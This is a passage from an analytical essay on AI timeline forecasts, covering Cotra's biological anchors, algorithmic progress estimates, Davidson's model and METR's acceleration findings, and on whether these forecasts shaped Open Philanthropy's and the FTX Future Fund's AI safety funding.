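This is a problem for every forecast that multiplies computation by algorithmic progress. If the gain from transformers grows as developers train larger models, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from spending more. A slowdown in spending would then slow both the growth in computation and algorithmic progress, and the later dates in the table would be more plausible than they look.

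#### Was Cotra right after all?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the later correction, added up to less than tenfold after 2018. This is about 30% a year, almost exactly Cotra's number. The essay attributes much of the rest of the apparent progress to better training data, adjustments for particular hardware, and new kinds of training that don't really count as efficiency gains.

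OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a small open project matched its performance for $73, a 600-fold saving. One essay suggests that this saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from data.

The essay's 30% leaves out gains from better data, which Cotra's number needed to include. Her model depends on how much less computation a developer needs for the same result, and better data reduce that just as a better algorithm does. Data and learning algorithms together give a 40-fold gain in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. This happens to match the image evidence, and both examples involve catching up with a small old model. So the essay gives a decent reason to doubt the threefold figure for small models, but it doesn't show that 1.3 was right.

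### How fast are algorithms improving now?

The most careful recent estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, finds even faster algorithmic progress than Alexander's review, though the uncertainty is enormous. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. To measure how much ability extra computation adds, they compared models within families of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of computation. They then calculated how much of the improvement in the best models extra computation could not explain.

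Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. Depending on which family of Llama models they used, the range ran from no fall at all to 50-fold. Keeping Epoch's 3.6 for physical computation, the twelve-order gap gives these dates:

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| 3-fold | 2032 |
| 6-fold | 2029 |
| 50-fold | 2025 |

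The 2025 date has passed without AGI, so either the 50-fold figure is too high or the gap is wider than twelve orders of magnitude. The other dates span 13 years. Cotra said six years ago that she had studied this input the least, and researchers still can't measure it well enough to settle a forecast.

Kaplan supports the higher estimates, writing that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. He also thinks that public estimates of the computation used for Claude models have usually been too high. If a developer gets the same results with less computation than outsiders assumed, better algorithms must have contributed more. Kaplan can see data that outsiders can't, but his evidence comes from one company.

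### What did Davidson's 2023 model add?

Davidson's 2023 model, known as the compute-centric framework, lets AI systems speed up algorithmic progress, whose rate Cotra had fixed in advance. It kept the biological anchors method for estimating how much computation AGI would need and added an economic model of what happens on the way there:

1. Developers train larger models, which can do a growing share of the cognitive tasks that people get paid for.
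2. When AI can do about 6% of these tasks, investors recognize how much money is at stake and spending accelerates.
3. AI systems take over some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.
4. This makes the next models more capable, and they take over still more of the research.

Davidson's central assumption was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, or 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected the feedback to close that gap quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that he predicted AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

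The new steps moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, two years after her draft, even though she had become slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. By 2023, the two people mainly responsible for Open Philanthropy's forecasts that gave dates had abandoned the median near 2050.

Adding steps to a model also adds ways for it to go wrong. One critic examined Davidson's code and raised the assumed computation needed for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold, leaving the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The model then implausibly predicted that investors would wake up about two and a half years earlier, because the code also used the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements to set those for the easiest tasks.

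#### The recalculation to 2030

Davidson's model gives full automation in 2040 with his best guesses, and in late 2034 if only the growth rates are changed to Epoch's. Alexander makes the correction sound simpler than it was when he writes that the model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox enters Epoch's numbers.

Crox then made a more debatable change, judging that 2024 AI systems could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This implied that full automation needed about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Together, the changes gave a forecast of late 2028, and his average over a range of scenarios was 2030. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with evidence and that the true share could be a tenth of that or several times higher.

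Better data on inputs explain about half of the move to 2030, and a 5,000-fold cut in the requirement explains most of the rest. That cut is the kind of judgment that people criticized Cotra for making.

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

In February 2026 Alexander thought this feedback had barely begun to have an effect. The best evidence since then comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

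METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Acceleration caused by AI is very close to what Davidson added to the model, and it appeared about ten years before he expected AI to be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks.

The doubling is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

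An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, though their method often indicated accelerations in simulated data that contained none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

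On Ho and colleagues' scale, doubling the growth in ability means doubling the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained each year. If every developer had doubled its pace in late 2026, the date in the last row of the earlier table would move from 2032 to 2029. A pace 1.4 times as fast would move it to 2030. Both shifts are small compared with the 20 years between Cotra's date and Epoch's.

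### One wrong number, or the wrong method?

Alexander sees the report as a mostly sound model ruined by one bad estimate. Cotra assumed that progress would be smooth, that it would come largely from computation, and that improvements in algorithms could be measured as a multiple of computation. These assumptions have held up well. With accurate inputs, she would have forecast a date in the early 2030s, which would have been surprising in 2020.

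Critics answer that the method never had much connection to reality. One reply to Alexander compares it to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This works for the number of car dealerships in a country because people know something about each quantity. It fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to the answer, and the critic thinks the computation in the brains of ancient worms is such a guess. Averaging several anchors helps only if each is at least a noisy measurement of the right thing.

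David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, makes a more specific objection. Cotra estimated how much worse the algorithms of 2020 were than the brain partly by comparing other human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. But those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide very little evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

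An error in the starting year matters more if algorithms improve quickly. Suppose Cotra's requirement was right for the algorithms of 2010 or 2030 instead of 2020. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, as she assumed, this ten-year error changes the requirement about 14-fold and the forecast date by three years. If they improve threefold a year, it changes the requirement 59,000-fold and, using Epoch's growth rate for physical computation, the date by almost five years.

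The record so far supports Alexander on how much effective compute developers would have, or at least on how to forecast it, but it is much weaker evidence about how much they need. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP, using algorithms that have improved threefold a year since 2020, is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, yet the world economy is not growing ten times faster, so that anchor was probably too low. The short-horizon anchor is more than 100 times higher than 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor, on which the forecast mainly depends, is about 400,000 times higher, so neither has really been tested.

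As evidence on the requirement, Alexander points out that by early 2026, AI systems could do tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day. He thinks this rules out the anchor based on seconds. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizons describe training, and a model can go on to manage tasks much longer than its training horizon, as OpenAI's Dota system did.

The two sides also disagree about Yudkowsky's prediction that someone would find a better approach before brute force became affordable. Some critics think reasoning models were that approach, because they improved AI quickly while OpenAI was increasing training computation more slowly between generations. Others reply that letting a model think for longer soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Alexander thinks reasoning models were too small a change to be the kind of breakthrough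 Yudkowsky had in mind.

Older and cruder forecasts make it harder to give the method much credit if its forecast proves accurate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used the brain's computation to predict AGI in the late 2020s. If AGI arrives around 2030, they will have been more accurate than Cotra with a much simpler calculation. But Hans Moravec used similar reasoning in 1988 to predict 2010 and later changed the date to 2040, so a date produced this way may be right by luck.

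One response is to publish the range and leave out the headline date. A commenter on the dispute described writing a 2015 market forecast for carbon fiber in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so the commenter explained this to readers and gave them a flowchart of possible developments instead of a number. A funder could use a similar flowchart for AI, with each branch listing the grants that would make sense if those developments happened.

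### Which dates are still open?

All of the main forecasts could still turn out to be reasonable:

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 8% before 2030, median about 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI | 8% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median 2040 |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Median 2043 |
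| Crox, 2025 | Full automation of the economy | About 2030 |

Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, not with an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts still gave dates around the 2050s. If those experts are right, Cotra's original median will be about right too, because other mistakes will have canceled out her error on algorithms.

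Cotra's model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. If it did arrive before then, that would count heavily against the commissioned reports without strictly refuting them, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. A forecaster who had given it a 40% chance would deserve five times as much credit for the result.

Davidson's 2021 forecast is especially hard to score. His central assumption that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion now looks too low, since GPT-4.5 had reached about $400 million by 2025. Correcting it barely changes the forecast, because even a $100 billion run raised the chance of AGI by 2036 only to 13% in the version based on computation. The progress of the past five years also hardly affects the result, so a funder who reran the forecast to find out whether AGI had come closer since 2021 would have learned almost nothing.

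## Did the forecasts decide which safety work was funded?

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 because of a forecast it had not commissioned, Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky based it mainly on conversations with Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. The biological anchors and semi-informative priors reports came out more than four years later, after Open Philanthropy had made some of its largest AI grants.

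| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | Karnofsky publishes the 10% estimate |
| 2016 | $500,000 to MIRI |
| March 2017 | $30 million to OpenAI, over three years |
| January 2019 | $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), over five years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy announces its worldview investigations |
| April 2020 | $7.7 million to MIRI, over two years |
| September 2020 | Cotra's draft report gives a median of about 2050 |
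| March 2021 | Davidson's report gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 |
| August 2022 | Cotra moves to a median of 2040 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

The four grants total about $93 million, or 28% of the $336 million that one rough count gives for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2014. The two reports can't have decided the grants to OpenAI or to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, because Open Philanthropy made those grants before it announced its worldview investigations. The 2020 grant to MIRI is less clear-cut, because Cotra's draft was well advanced by then and colleagues could have read it.

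### What did the 2016 estimate change?

Karnofsky prioritized AI risk over Open Philanthropy's other focus areas in 2016 mainly by giving it more senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy would find any very large AI grants to make that year. So low spending in 2016 isn't good evidence that the estimate had no effect.

He looked 20 years ahead because he thought philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it supports the gradual growth of a field. By that standard, even a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was urgent.

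The estimate also weakened an objection to funding technical research. Karnofsky had put a lot of weight on the argument that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that safety work on the methods of 2016 would be wasted. That argument is less convincing if there is a real chance of transformative AI by 2036. The forecast was one of two reasons he changed his mind, the other being that he had come to think a substantial amount of technical work was worth doing however long AI took.

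The difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of AI arriving within 20 years mattered a lot. Karnofsky was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more, but only fairly confident that it would put it at 10% or more. Suppose a problem matters only if AI arrives within 20 years. To be as important as a problem that is certain to arise, it needs stakes 100 times as high if the chance is 1%, but only ten times as high if the chance is 10%. This comparison overstates the gap, because work on AI risk can also help if AI arrives later.

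He also worried about a bad argument for speculative causes, that the probability must be large enough to act on because nobody can prove it is tiny. To show that his 10% meant something, he named developments he thought less likely over the same period. He gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat, and the same for a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as the best targeted ones.

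Surveys and computing trends had a smaller role. Karnofsky wrote that he would have thought about the issue quite differently if researchers had put a 10% chance much further off, or if computers had clearly been decades from matching the brain's processing power. The surveys and trends were not why he made AI a high priority, but they could have stopped him from doing so, and a grants database would not show that kind of influence.

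Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, listed AI risk first, followed by the effective altruism community and the general properties of promising ideas. The change of mind that mattered most for funding had therefore happened by September 2016, while Open Philanthropy was still relying on Muehlhauser's review of other people's forecasts.

### What did the reports add?

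By 2021 Karnofsky had much more to work with. He combined the surveys of researchers, Cotra's anchors and Davidson's priors into a public summary of his own view, which he later quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | Up to 40–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
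| 2100 | About 67% | About 33% to 80–90% |

The combination was a judgment, not a formula, but it seems to have leaned heavily on Cotra. Her model gave a 78% chance by 2100 and Davidson's central estimate was 20%. If these had been the only two inputs, Karnofsky's two-thirds would imply about 80% of the weight on Cotra:

0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 20% = 66%

This ignores the surveys and the difference between transformative AI and AGI, so the weights are only a rough guide.

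The surprising number is the one for 2036, which was the same "at least 10%" that he had published in 2016, even though five of the 20 years had passed without transformative AI. If the yearly chance is constant and 10% is right for 20 years, the chance for the remaining 15 is 7.6%. Keeping the figure at 10% therefore moved his forecast slightly toward earlier arrival, a very small change after years of work by several people.

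The funder already believed the conclusion and was acting on it when the forecasts were published, but the work still had some use. In 2016 Karnofsky could only point to undocumented conversations, while by 2021 outsiders could examine three kinds of evidence and dispute each. Karnofsky had also argued in 2016 that past overoptimism about AI was weak evidence against his estimate, since he could find only one period, before the mid-1970s, when researchers had clearly expected too much too soon. Davidson's report later made a similar argument quantitatively.

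The people involved thought this research affected decisions. In an interview about the essays he was writing in 2021, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent based on the essays' hypothesis. When Carlsmith left the organization, he thanked it for work with "such a direct path from research to concrete impact". People are unlikely to call their own research irrelevant in a farewell message, and Carlsmith had also worked on how dangerous AI would be, not just on when it would arrive. Still, these statements make it unlikely that the reports were ignored.

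The reports may have affected funding by leaving the estimate where it was. Davidson's report was well below the "tens of percent" that Cotra thought would move more money toward AI risk, and Karnofsky's summary gave only 10%. If the reports had supported 40% by 2036, Open Philanthropy might have hired faster or cut other programs. Nobody can point to a grant that the reports stopped, but a larger program that never happened would leave no record. Yudkowsky thinks something close to this went wrong.

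### What does Yudkowsky say happened?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky published his account of Open Philanthropy's history and asked people who had been there to refute it. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report on timelines and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, represented the organization's view. By his account, they also told him to expect this view to determine MIRI's chances of funding.

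He also said in advance that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT came out. Evidence that such people could speak freely inside Open Philanthropy would not count, because organizations often tolerate dissent they don't act on.

Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's public acknowledgment of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would not count in its favor. He compared it to a sinking ship on which someone is shouting for passengers to get to the lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit stands up and announces that, by his expert analysis, there is a 10% chance of the ship taking on enough water to sink as early as next week. The man has technically admitted the danger, but he has made passengers less likely to leave.

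Yudkowsky's recollection is direct evidence, since he was the person being advised. But Carlsmith's report on power-seeking came out in 2021, so the conversation probably took place around then or later, too late to explain the grants of 2016 to 2020. The recollection also combines a forecast date with a level of risk. A grantmaker who expected transformative AI in 2030 but thought the chance of catastrophe was 5% might have turned down MIRI too.

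#### The replies

Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, cited his planning for AGI to arrive within ten, five or three years, but listed no grants that resulted from it. He conceded that his AI timelines may have been bad, since he now puts the chance of AGI by about 2031 above 50%, and said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an earlier exchange.

Karnofsky did not accept that acting on shorter timelines would have led to better grants. Some people with short timelines had wanted less policy work. They had also urged Open Philanthropy to give away as much money as possible, and to fund generously anything that could plausibly absorb it. Karnofsky wrote that he would not wish for more of this attitude toward spending even if AGI were a year away.

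Shlegeris's sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and posed more risk than Yudkowsky described. Many staff members gave median estimates under 30 years, and many gave extra weight to early arrival. Shlegeris suggested asking what the organization would have done if it had assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%. He thought its AI safety work would have been massively different.

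Shah, who had worked at a research center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with part of Yudkowsky's account. He wrote that if you had to ascribe one set of beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, it would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought it would have made much the same grants for technical research if it had expected AI sooner. He said he knew nothing about its willingness to fund communications work, which would include the public warnings that Yudkowsky most wanted. He didn't recall many communications projects being ready for money in 2020, however.

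#### Were the funders' own dates early or late?

Yudkowsky remembered that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. But the philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, wrote that his impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report suggested. He said that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers had argued for timelines of only five years, and many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

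The documents support what Yudkowsky said about Karnofsky. In 2021, Karnofsky's 50% date was 2060, a decade later than Cotra's. This doesn't contradict MacAskill, who was describing a wider circle, but Karnofsky, not the advisers, ran the AI program.

There is also a record from 2017, when Toby Ord asked eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that "Oxford EA" as a whole had a median 30 years away. It is much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy's grants, because the institute received money and did not control the funder.

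Some people may also have kept short timelines private. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would convince others that AI was important to build, but not that it was dangerous. If this was common, Cotra's report may have given outsiders a later date than some of the funder's advisers had in mind. The commenter could not name the hosts, so the account is hard to check.

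By the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy also had an internal model that gave earlier dates. Someone who worked on the engineering for Davidson's compute-centric model confirmed in the same discussion that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features and answering reviewers, and had a nearly final version before ChatGPT came out. By then Cotra had also moved her median to 2040. Yudkowsky's criticism of the median near 2050 is therefore strongest for the roughly two years from the autumn of 2020 to the summer of 2022.

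### Do the grants fit these memories?

Yearly totals are a poor way to test this. The $55 million for CSET was larger than the rough estimate of $50 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024, so the 2019 total depends mostly on one decision. A chart of spending by year would show a spike before the reports came out, which readers could easily mistake for proof that the reports reduced spending. It makes more sense to apply Shlegeris's test to each large grant.

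The OpenAI grant fits his account best. OpenAI was little more than a year old in March 2017. The $30 million was only 3% of what OpenAI's backers had already committed, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with the company, not from the work the money would fund. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. A funder who was sure that AI would arrive after 2047 would have had little reason to pay so much for influence over a new company that might not exist by then, but one who gave a 10% chance to arrival by 2036 could reasonably think that OpenAI might be among the companies that built it.

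The same grant is a reason not to assume that shorter timelines lead to the right decisions. Open Philanthropy entered the partnership because it was acting on the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, yet many people with short timelines thought the partnership was a mistake. Critics argued that Open Philanthropy had helped a company that would speed up AI development. Karnofsky later accepted that running such a company poses big risks to the world, although he didn't think the grant had been crucial to OpenAI at any point.

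Open Philanthropy could have made its grant to CSET on almost any timeline, so the grant doesn't help decide between the two sides. A new policy center needs time to recruit staff and win the trust of officials, which fits a median forecast of 2050. But a government facing transformative AI in 2030 would also need informed advisers, and a center that opened in 2019 would have had 11 years to train them.

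#### MIRI

The grants to MIRI, Yudkowsky's own organization, don't show a clear effect of timelines, though they should be the best test of his claim that long timelines controlled funding. The first grant, in 2016, was small, and according to one commenter in the 2025 discussion, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have chosen any amount between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest partly because of the signal it would send. That reason concerned how the grant would reflect on MIRI rather than when AI would arrive.

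MIRI's 2020 grant was 15 times as large. Open Philanthropy made it five months before Cotra made her draft public, at about the time when, according to Shah, the organization's median forecast was around 30 years away. A long median therefore didn't stop it from giving MIRI millions of dollars. Yudkowsky could answer that the staff who spoke to him were describing what would happen next, and the earlier grants don't disprove that.

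#### Where a timeline does appear in the reasons

A staff member explaining Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants linked them more directly to timing. The staff member listed several open questions, including which risks were most serious, when the worst of them might occur and what would reduce them. Because these questions were unresolved, most of the funding had gone to developing talent, basic knowledge and scientific research, with less for groups that advocate specific measures.

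You would expect this from a funder that is very unsure of the date. Training people can help in 2030 or 2050, while a campaign for a particular law might come too early or aim at the wrong problem. If Open Philanthropy had been confident of arrival by 2030, it would have had more reason to back specific measures and accept that some would turn out badly. So the effect Yudkowsky is looking for is more plausible in policy and public communication than in technical research, where Shah saw little of it.

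It still isn't clear how much of the pattern is due to timelines. In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground. He also worried that people he funded to discuss misuse of AI would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, which could lead to premature regulation. Someone with a shorter timeline might worry less about acting too early but just as much about bad laws.

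A single institutional forecast can't be inferred from individual grants either. Open Philanthropy has said that its staff often disagreed about which AI grants were good enough, and that it never decided by majority vote. Two people could approve the same grant for different reasons, one because they expected AI in 2030 and the other because they thought the field would need trained researchers in 2050. Shlegeris made a similar point about beliefs, writing that many people with different approaches had worked at the organization and that they had changed over time. His claim that most of the money targeted earlier arrival is therefore a well-placed insider's impression. The only document he cited for it, Karnofsky's 2016 post, shows that the chance of early arrival raised the priority of AI risk, but not where most of the later money went.

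### Why did Open Philanthropy spend slowly?

The two spending models described earlier give different answers on whether a median forecast near 2050 can explain the slow spending. The field's spending rate of at most 3% a year was in line with the simpler model's rate for that date, but below the rate in Cook and Corlouer's model. Funders who accepted the 2050 date could therefore have justified either what they spent or a lot more.

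Karnofsky's reasons in 2016 were mostly practical. Open Philanthropy had too few staff for the money it had, and by default it preferred causes with plenty of grants ready to make, which AI risk lacked. He expected finding good opportunities to take a lot of staff time, and thought it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large amounts. It had ruled out using nontechnical staff alone to choose between research proposals. It wanted machine learning researchers to make those judgments, and was still building the relationships it needed for that.

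Open Philanthropy was building relationships mostly with established researchers. In early 2016, its staff requested 35 conversations about the new program, especially with skeptics and potential critics, and had 25. About three-quarters of those they spoke to were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. One commenter in the 2025 discussion had heard that academics in such interviews dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility if it seemed too close to MIRI. This is a rumor, but it fits the reported reason for the small first grant. Shlegeris objected that a funder can want people to take an organization more seriously without wanting to be seen as its champion.

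Reputation continued to matter, and a donor could worry about it whatever their AI timeline. Moskovitz, whose money paid for most of the grants, later agreed that some kinds of work were bad for effective altruism's public image and for him. His example was research on whether digital minds could matter morally, which he thought made people associate concern about AI safety with films about conscious machines.

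#### Can these explanations be separated from timelines?

If a lack of staff was the main limit on spending, a forecast of shorter timelines would have raised spending only if it led Open Philanthropy to hire more people. If the main limit was a lack of grantees, the forecast would first have had to lead to more training programs. But a funder who thinks an embarrassing grant will damage its work might hold back even with three years left.

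Karnofsky's rejection of aggressive spending is the most useful evidence here. He now expects AGI far sooner than he did in 2021, but he still doesn't wish he had pushed money out faster for its own sake. If he is right about his own motives, his standard for a good grant did not depend much on when he expected AGI. But he is defending his own decisions, and it would be uncomfortable for him to conclude that a better forecast would have led him to double the budget in 2017.

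Beliefs about timing may also have contributed to the practical limits. Open Philanthropy was short of qualified people in 2020, but it had been choosing whom to hire and train since 2015. A funder with a median forecast of 2030 might have started more training programs, paid more to attract senior staff, or moved people across from other causes. It would then have faced fewer bottlenecks by 2020. Someone who looked only at the 2020 decisions would blame the staff shortage and miss that an earlier forecast may have helped cause it.

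It is hard to say how large this effect was. Karnofsky was already giving AI extra staff time in 2016 because of his 10% estimate, so the forecast in use was moving resources in the direction critics wanted. Shah thought one of Open Philanthropy's biggest strengths between 2016 and 2020 was the effort it put into the possibility that AGI wasn't a long way off, when most people acted as though it was. Yudkowsky judges the same record by a much higher standard, which is what a funder should have done if it had understood the danger. Open Philanthropy was acting on unusually short timelines compared with other large donors in 2016, but not compared with the 2034 median of Ord's colleagues a year later.

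### Did funding change when the dates moved?

Karnofsky's median forecast has moved from 2060 to about 2031 since his 2021 summary. If forecasts determined the budget, spending should have risen steeply. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median from 2050 to 2030 triples the recommended spending rate for a problem of medium difficulty.

The rough figures show a smaller increase. The $336 million averages about $31 million a year over the 11 years from 2014 to 2024, compared with about $50 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is probably too low, so the true increase may be larger. Karnofsky had also stopped overseeing the work by 2024, so his personal forecast is a weaker guide to the organization's plans.

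Even an increase after 2022 would be hard to attribute to forecasting. ChatGPT made AI risk easier to explain, brought new people into the field and gave researchers better systems to study. These changes would have created more good grant opportunities even if nobody had changed their timelines. Yudkowsky thinks that only ChatGPT ended the impasse. A senior grantmaker for technical AI safety later said that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more and hoped to fund new organizations, academic projects and training grants, among other things. In 2016 Karnofsky had seen very few opportunities of this kind.

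## What happened when funders offered prizes for changing their minds?

Two funders have offered cash for arguments that would change their views on AI. The FTX Future Fund opened the first contest in September 2022 but never awarded its prizes, because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money it gave away, collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest in 2023, and all six winners broadly argued for longer AI timelines or lower risk.

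### What would have changed the Future Fund's mind?

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead listed three probabilities and offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved one of them far enough, and $1.5 million for a still larger move.

| Claim | Current view | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
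| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Smaller prizes included $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions, or the standard critique of the fund's view. The fund promised to award six prizes worth at least $195,000 even if no essay changed these probabilities.

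The fund would judge the entries itself, but as a check on its fairness, Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000, up to once per question. Beckstead accepted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might not want to admit a mistake.

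The Future Fund wrote down its probabilities beforehand, along with which changes to them would matter. Beckstead said that learning the fund was badly wrong about AI "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". This is unusually direct evidence that a funder meant a forecast to guide its grants. Most of the evidence about how forecasts affected Open Philanthropy's grants comes from people's memories and from guesses about what it would otherwise have funded.

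The prize offer is still only evidence of an intention. The announcement didn't specify which grants the fund would drop at 10% or add at 45%. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and might not match those of colleagues or donors. One reader found it odd to spend so much on changing a single person's views.

The announcement also shows that Open Philanthropy's reports had reached a second large donor. To explain the personal reasoning behind the 20%, Beckstead cited Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and gave a view of computing requirements similar to Cotra's. But Beckstead had long believed that computers would eventually match brains and that a sensible starting estimate gave AGI a real chance within 20 years. As with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, the reports seem to have supported a view Beckstead already held.

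### Were these the right thresholds?

The Future Fund's starting estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 implies about a 10% chance within ten years, if the probability is spread evenly over 20 years. In the earlier example with two projects, a funder should switch from the slow one to the quick one when the ten-year chance reaches 17%, so the Future Fund would start by choosing the slow project. Raising its estimate to 45% by 2043 would put the ten-year chance at about 22% and favor the quick project. Lowering the estimate to 10% would still favor the slow project, so the change would matter mainly by making AI a lower priority than other causes.

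One reader suggested paying in proportion to how far an essay shifted the funder's probabilities. Another replied that small shifts are worth much less than a proportional payment would imply. Suppose a funder gives early and late arrival a 50% chance each, splits its money equally between preparing for the two, and gets diminishing returns from both. If the chance of early arrival rises to 51%, the funder moves 1% of its budget and gains a little on each dollar moved. If it rises to 60%, the funder moves ten times as much money and gains about ten times as much on each dollar, so the larger shift is worth roughly 100 times as much. This is a good reason to reserve the largest prizes for essays that shift the probabilities substantially.

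The contest left out some arguments that could matter just as much. A reader pointed out that learning that AI safety would cost ten times as much to solve as the fund thought should affect its priorities about as much as learning that the risk was 1.5% instead of 15%. Only the second discovery could win $1.5 million. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could judge fairly cleanly.

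The thresholds also made it somewhat easier to win by arguing for later dates. Lowering someone's probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as if it will. Raising it to 45% takes evidence that is 3.3 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. For the $1.5 million prizes, the ratios were about 8 for later dates and 12 for earlier ones, and the gap was wider still on the risk question. This imbalance was probably an accident of thinking in percentages, but it is relevant to the later complaint that such contests favor reassuring arguments.

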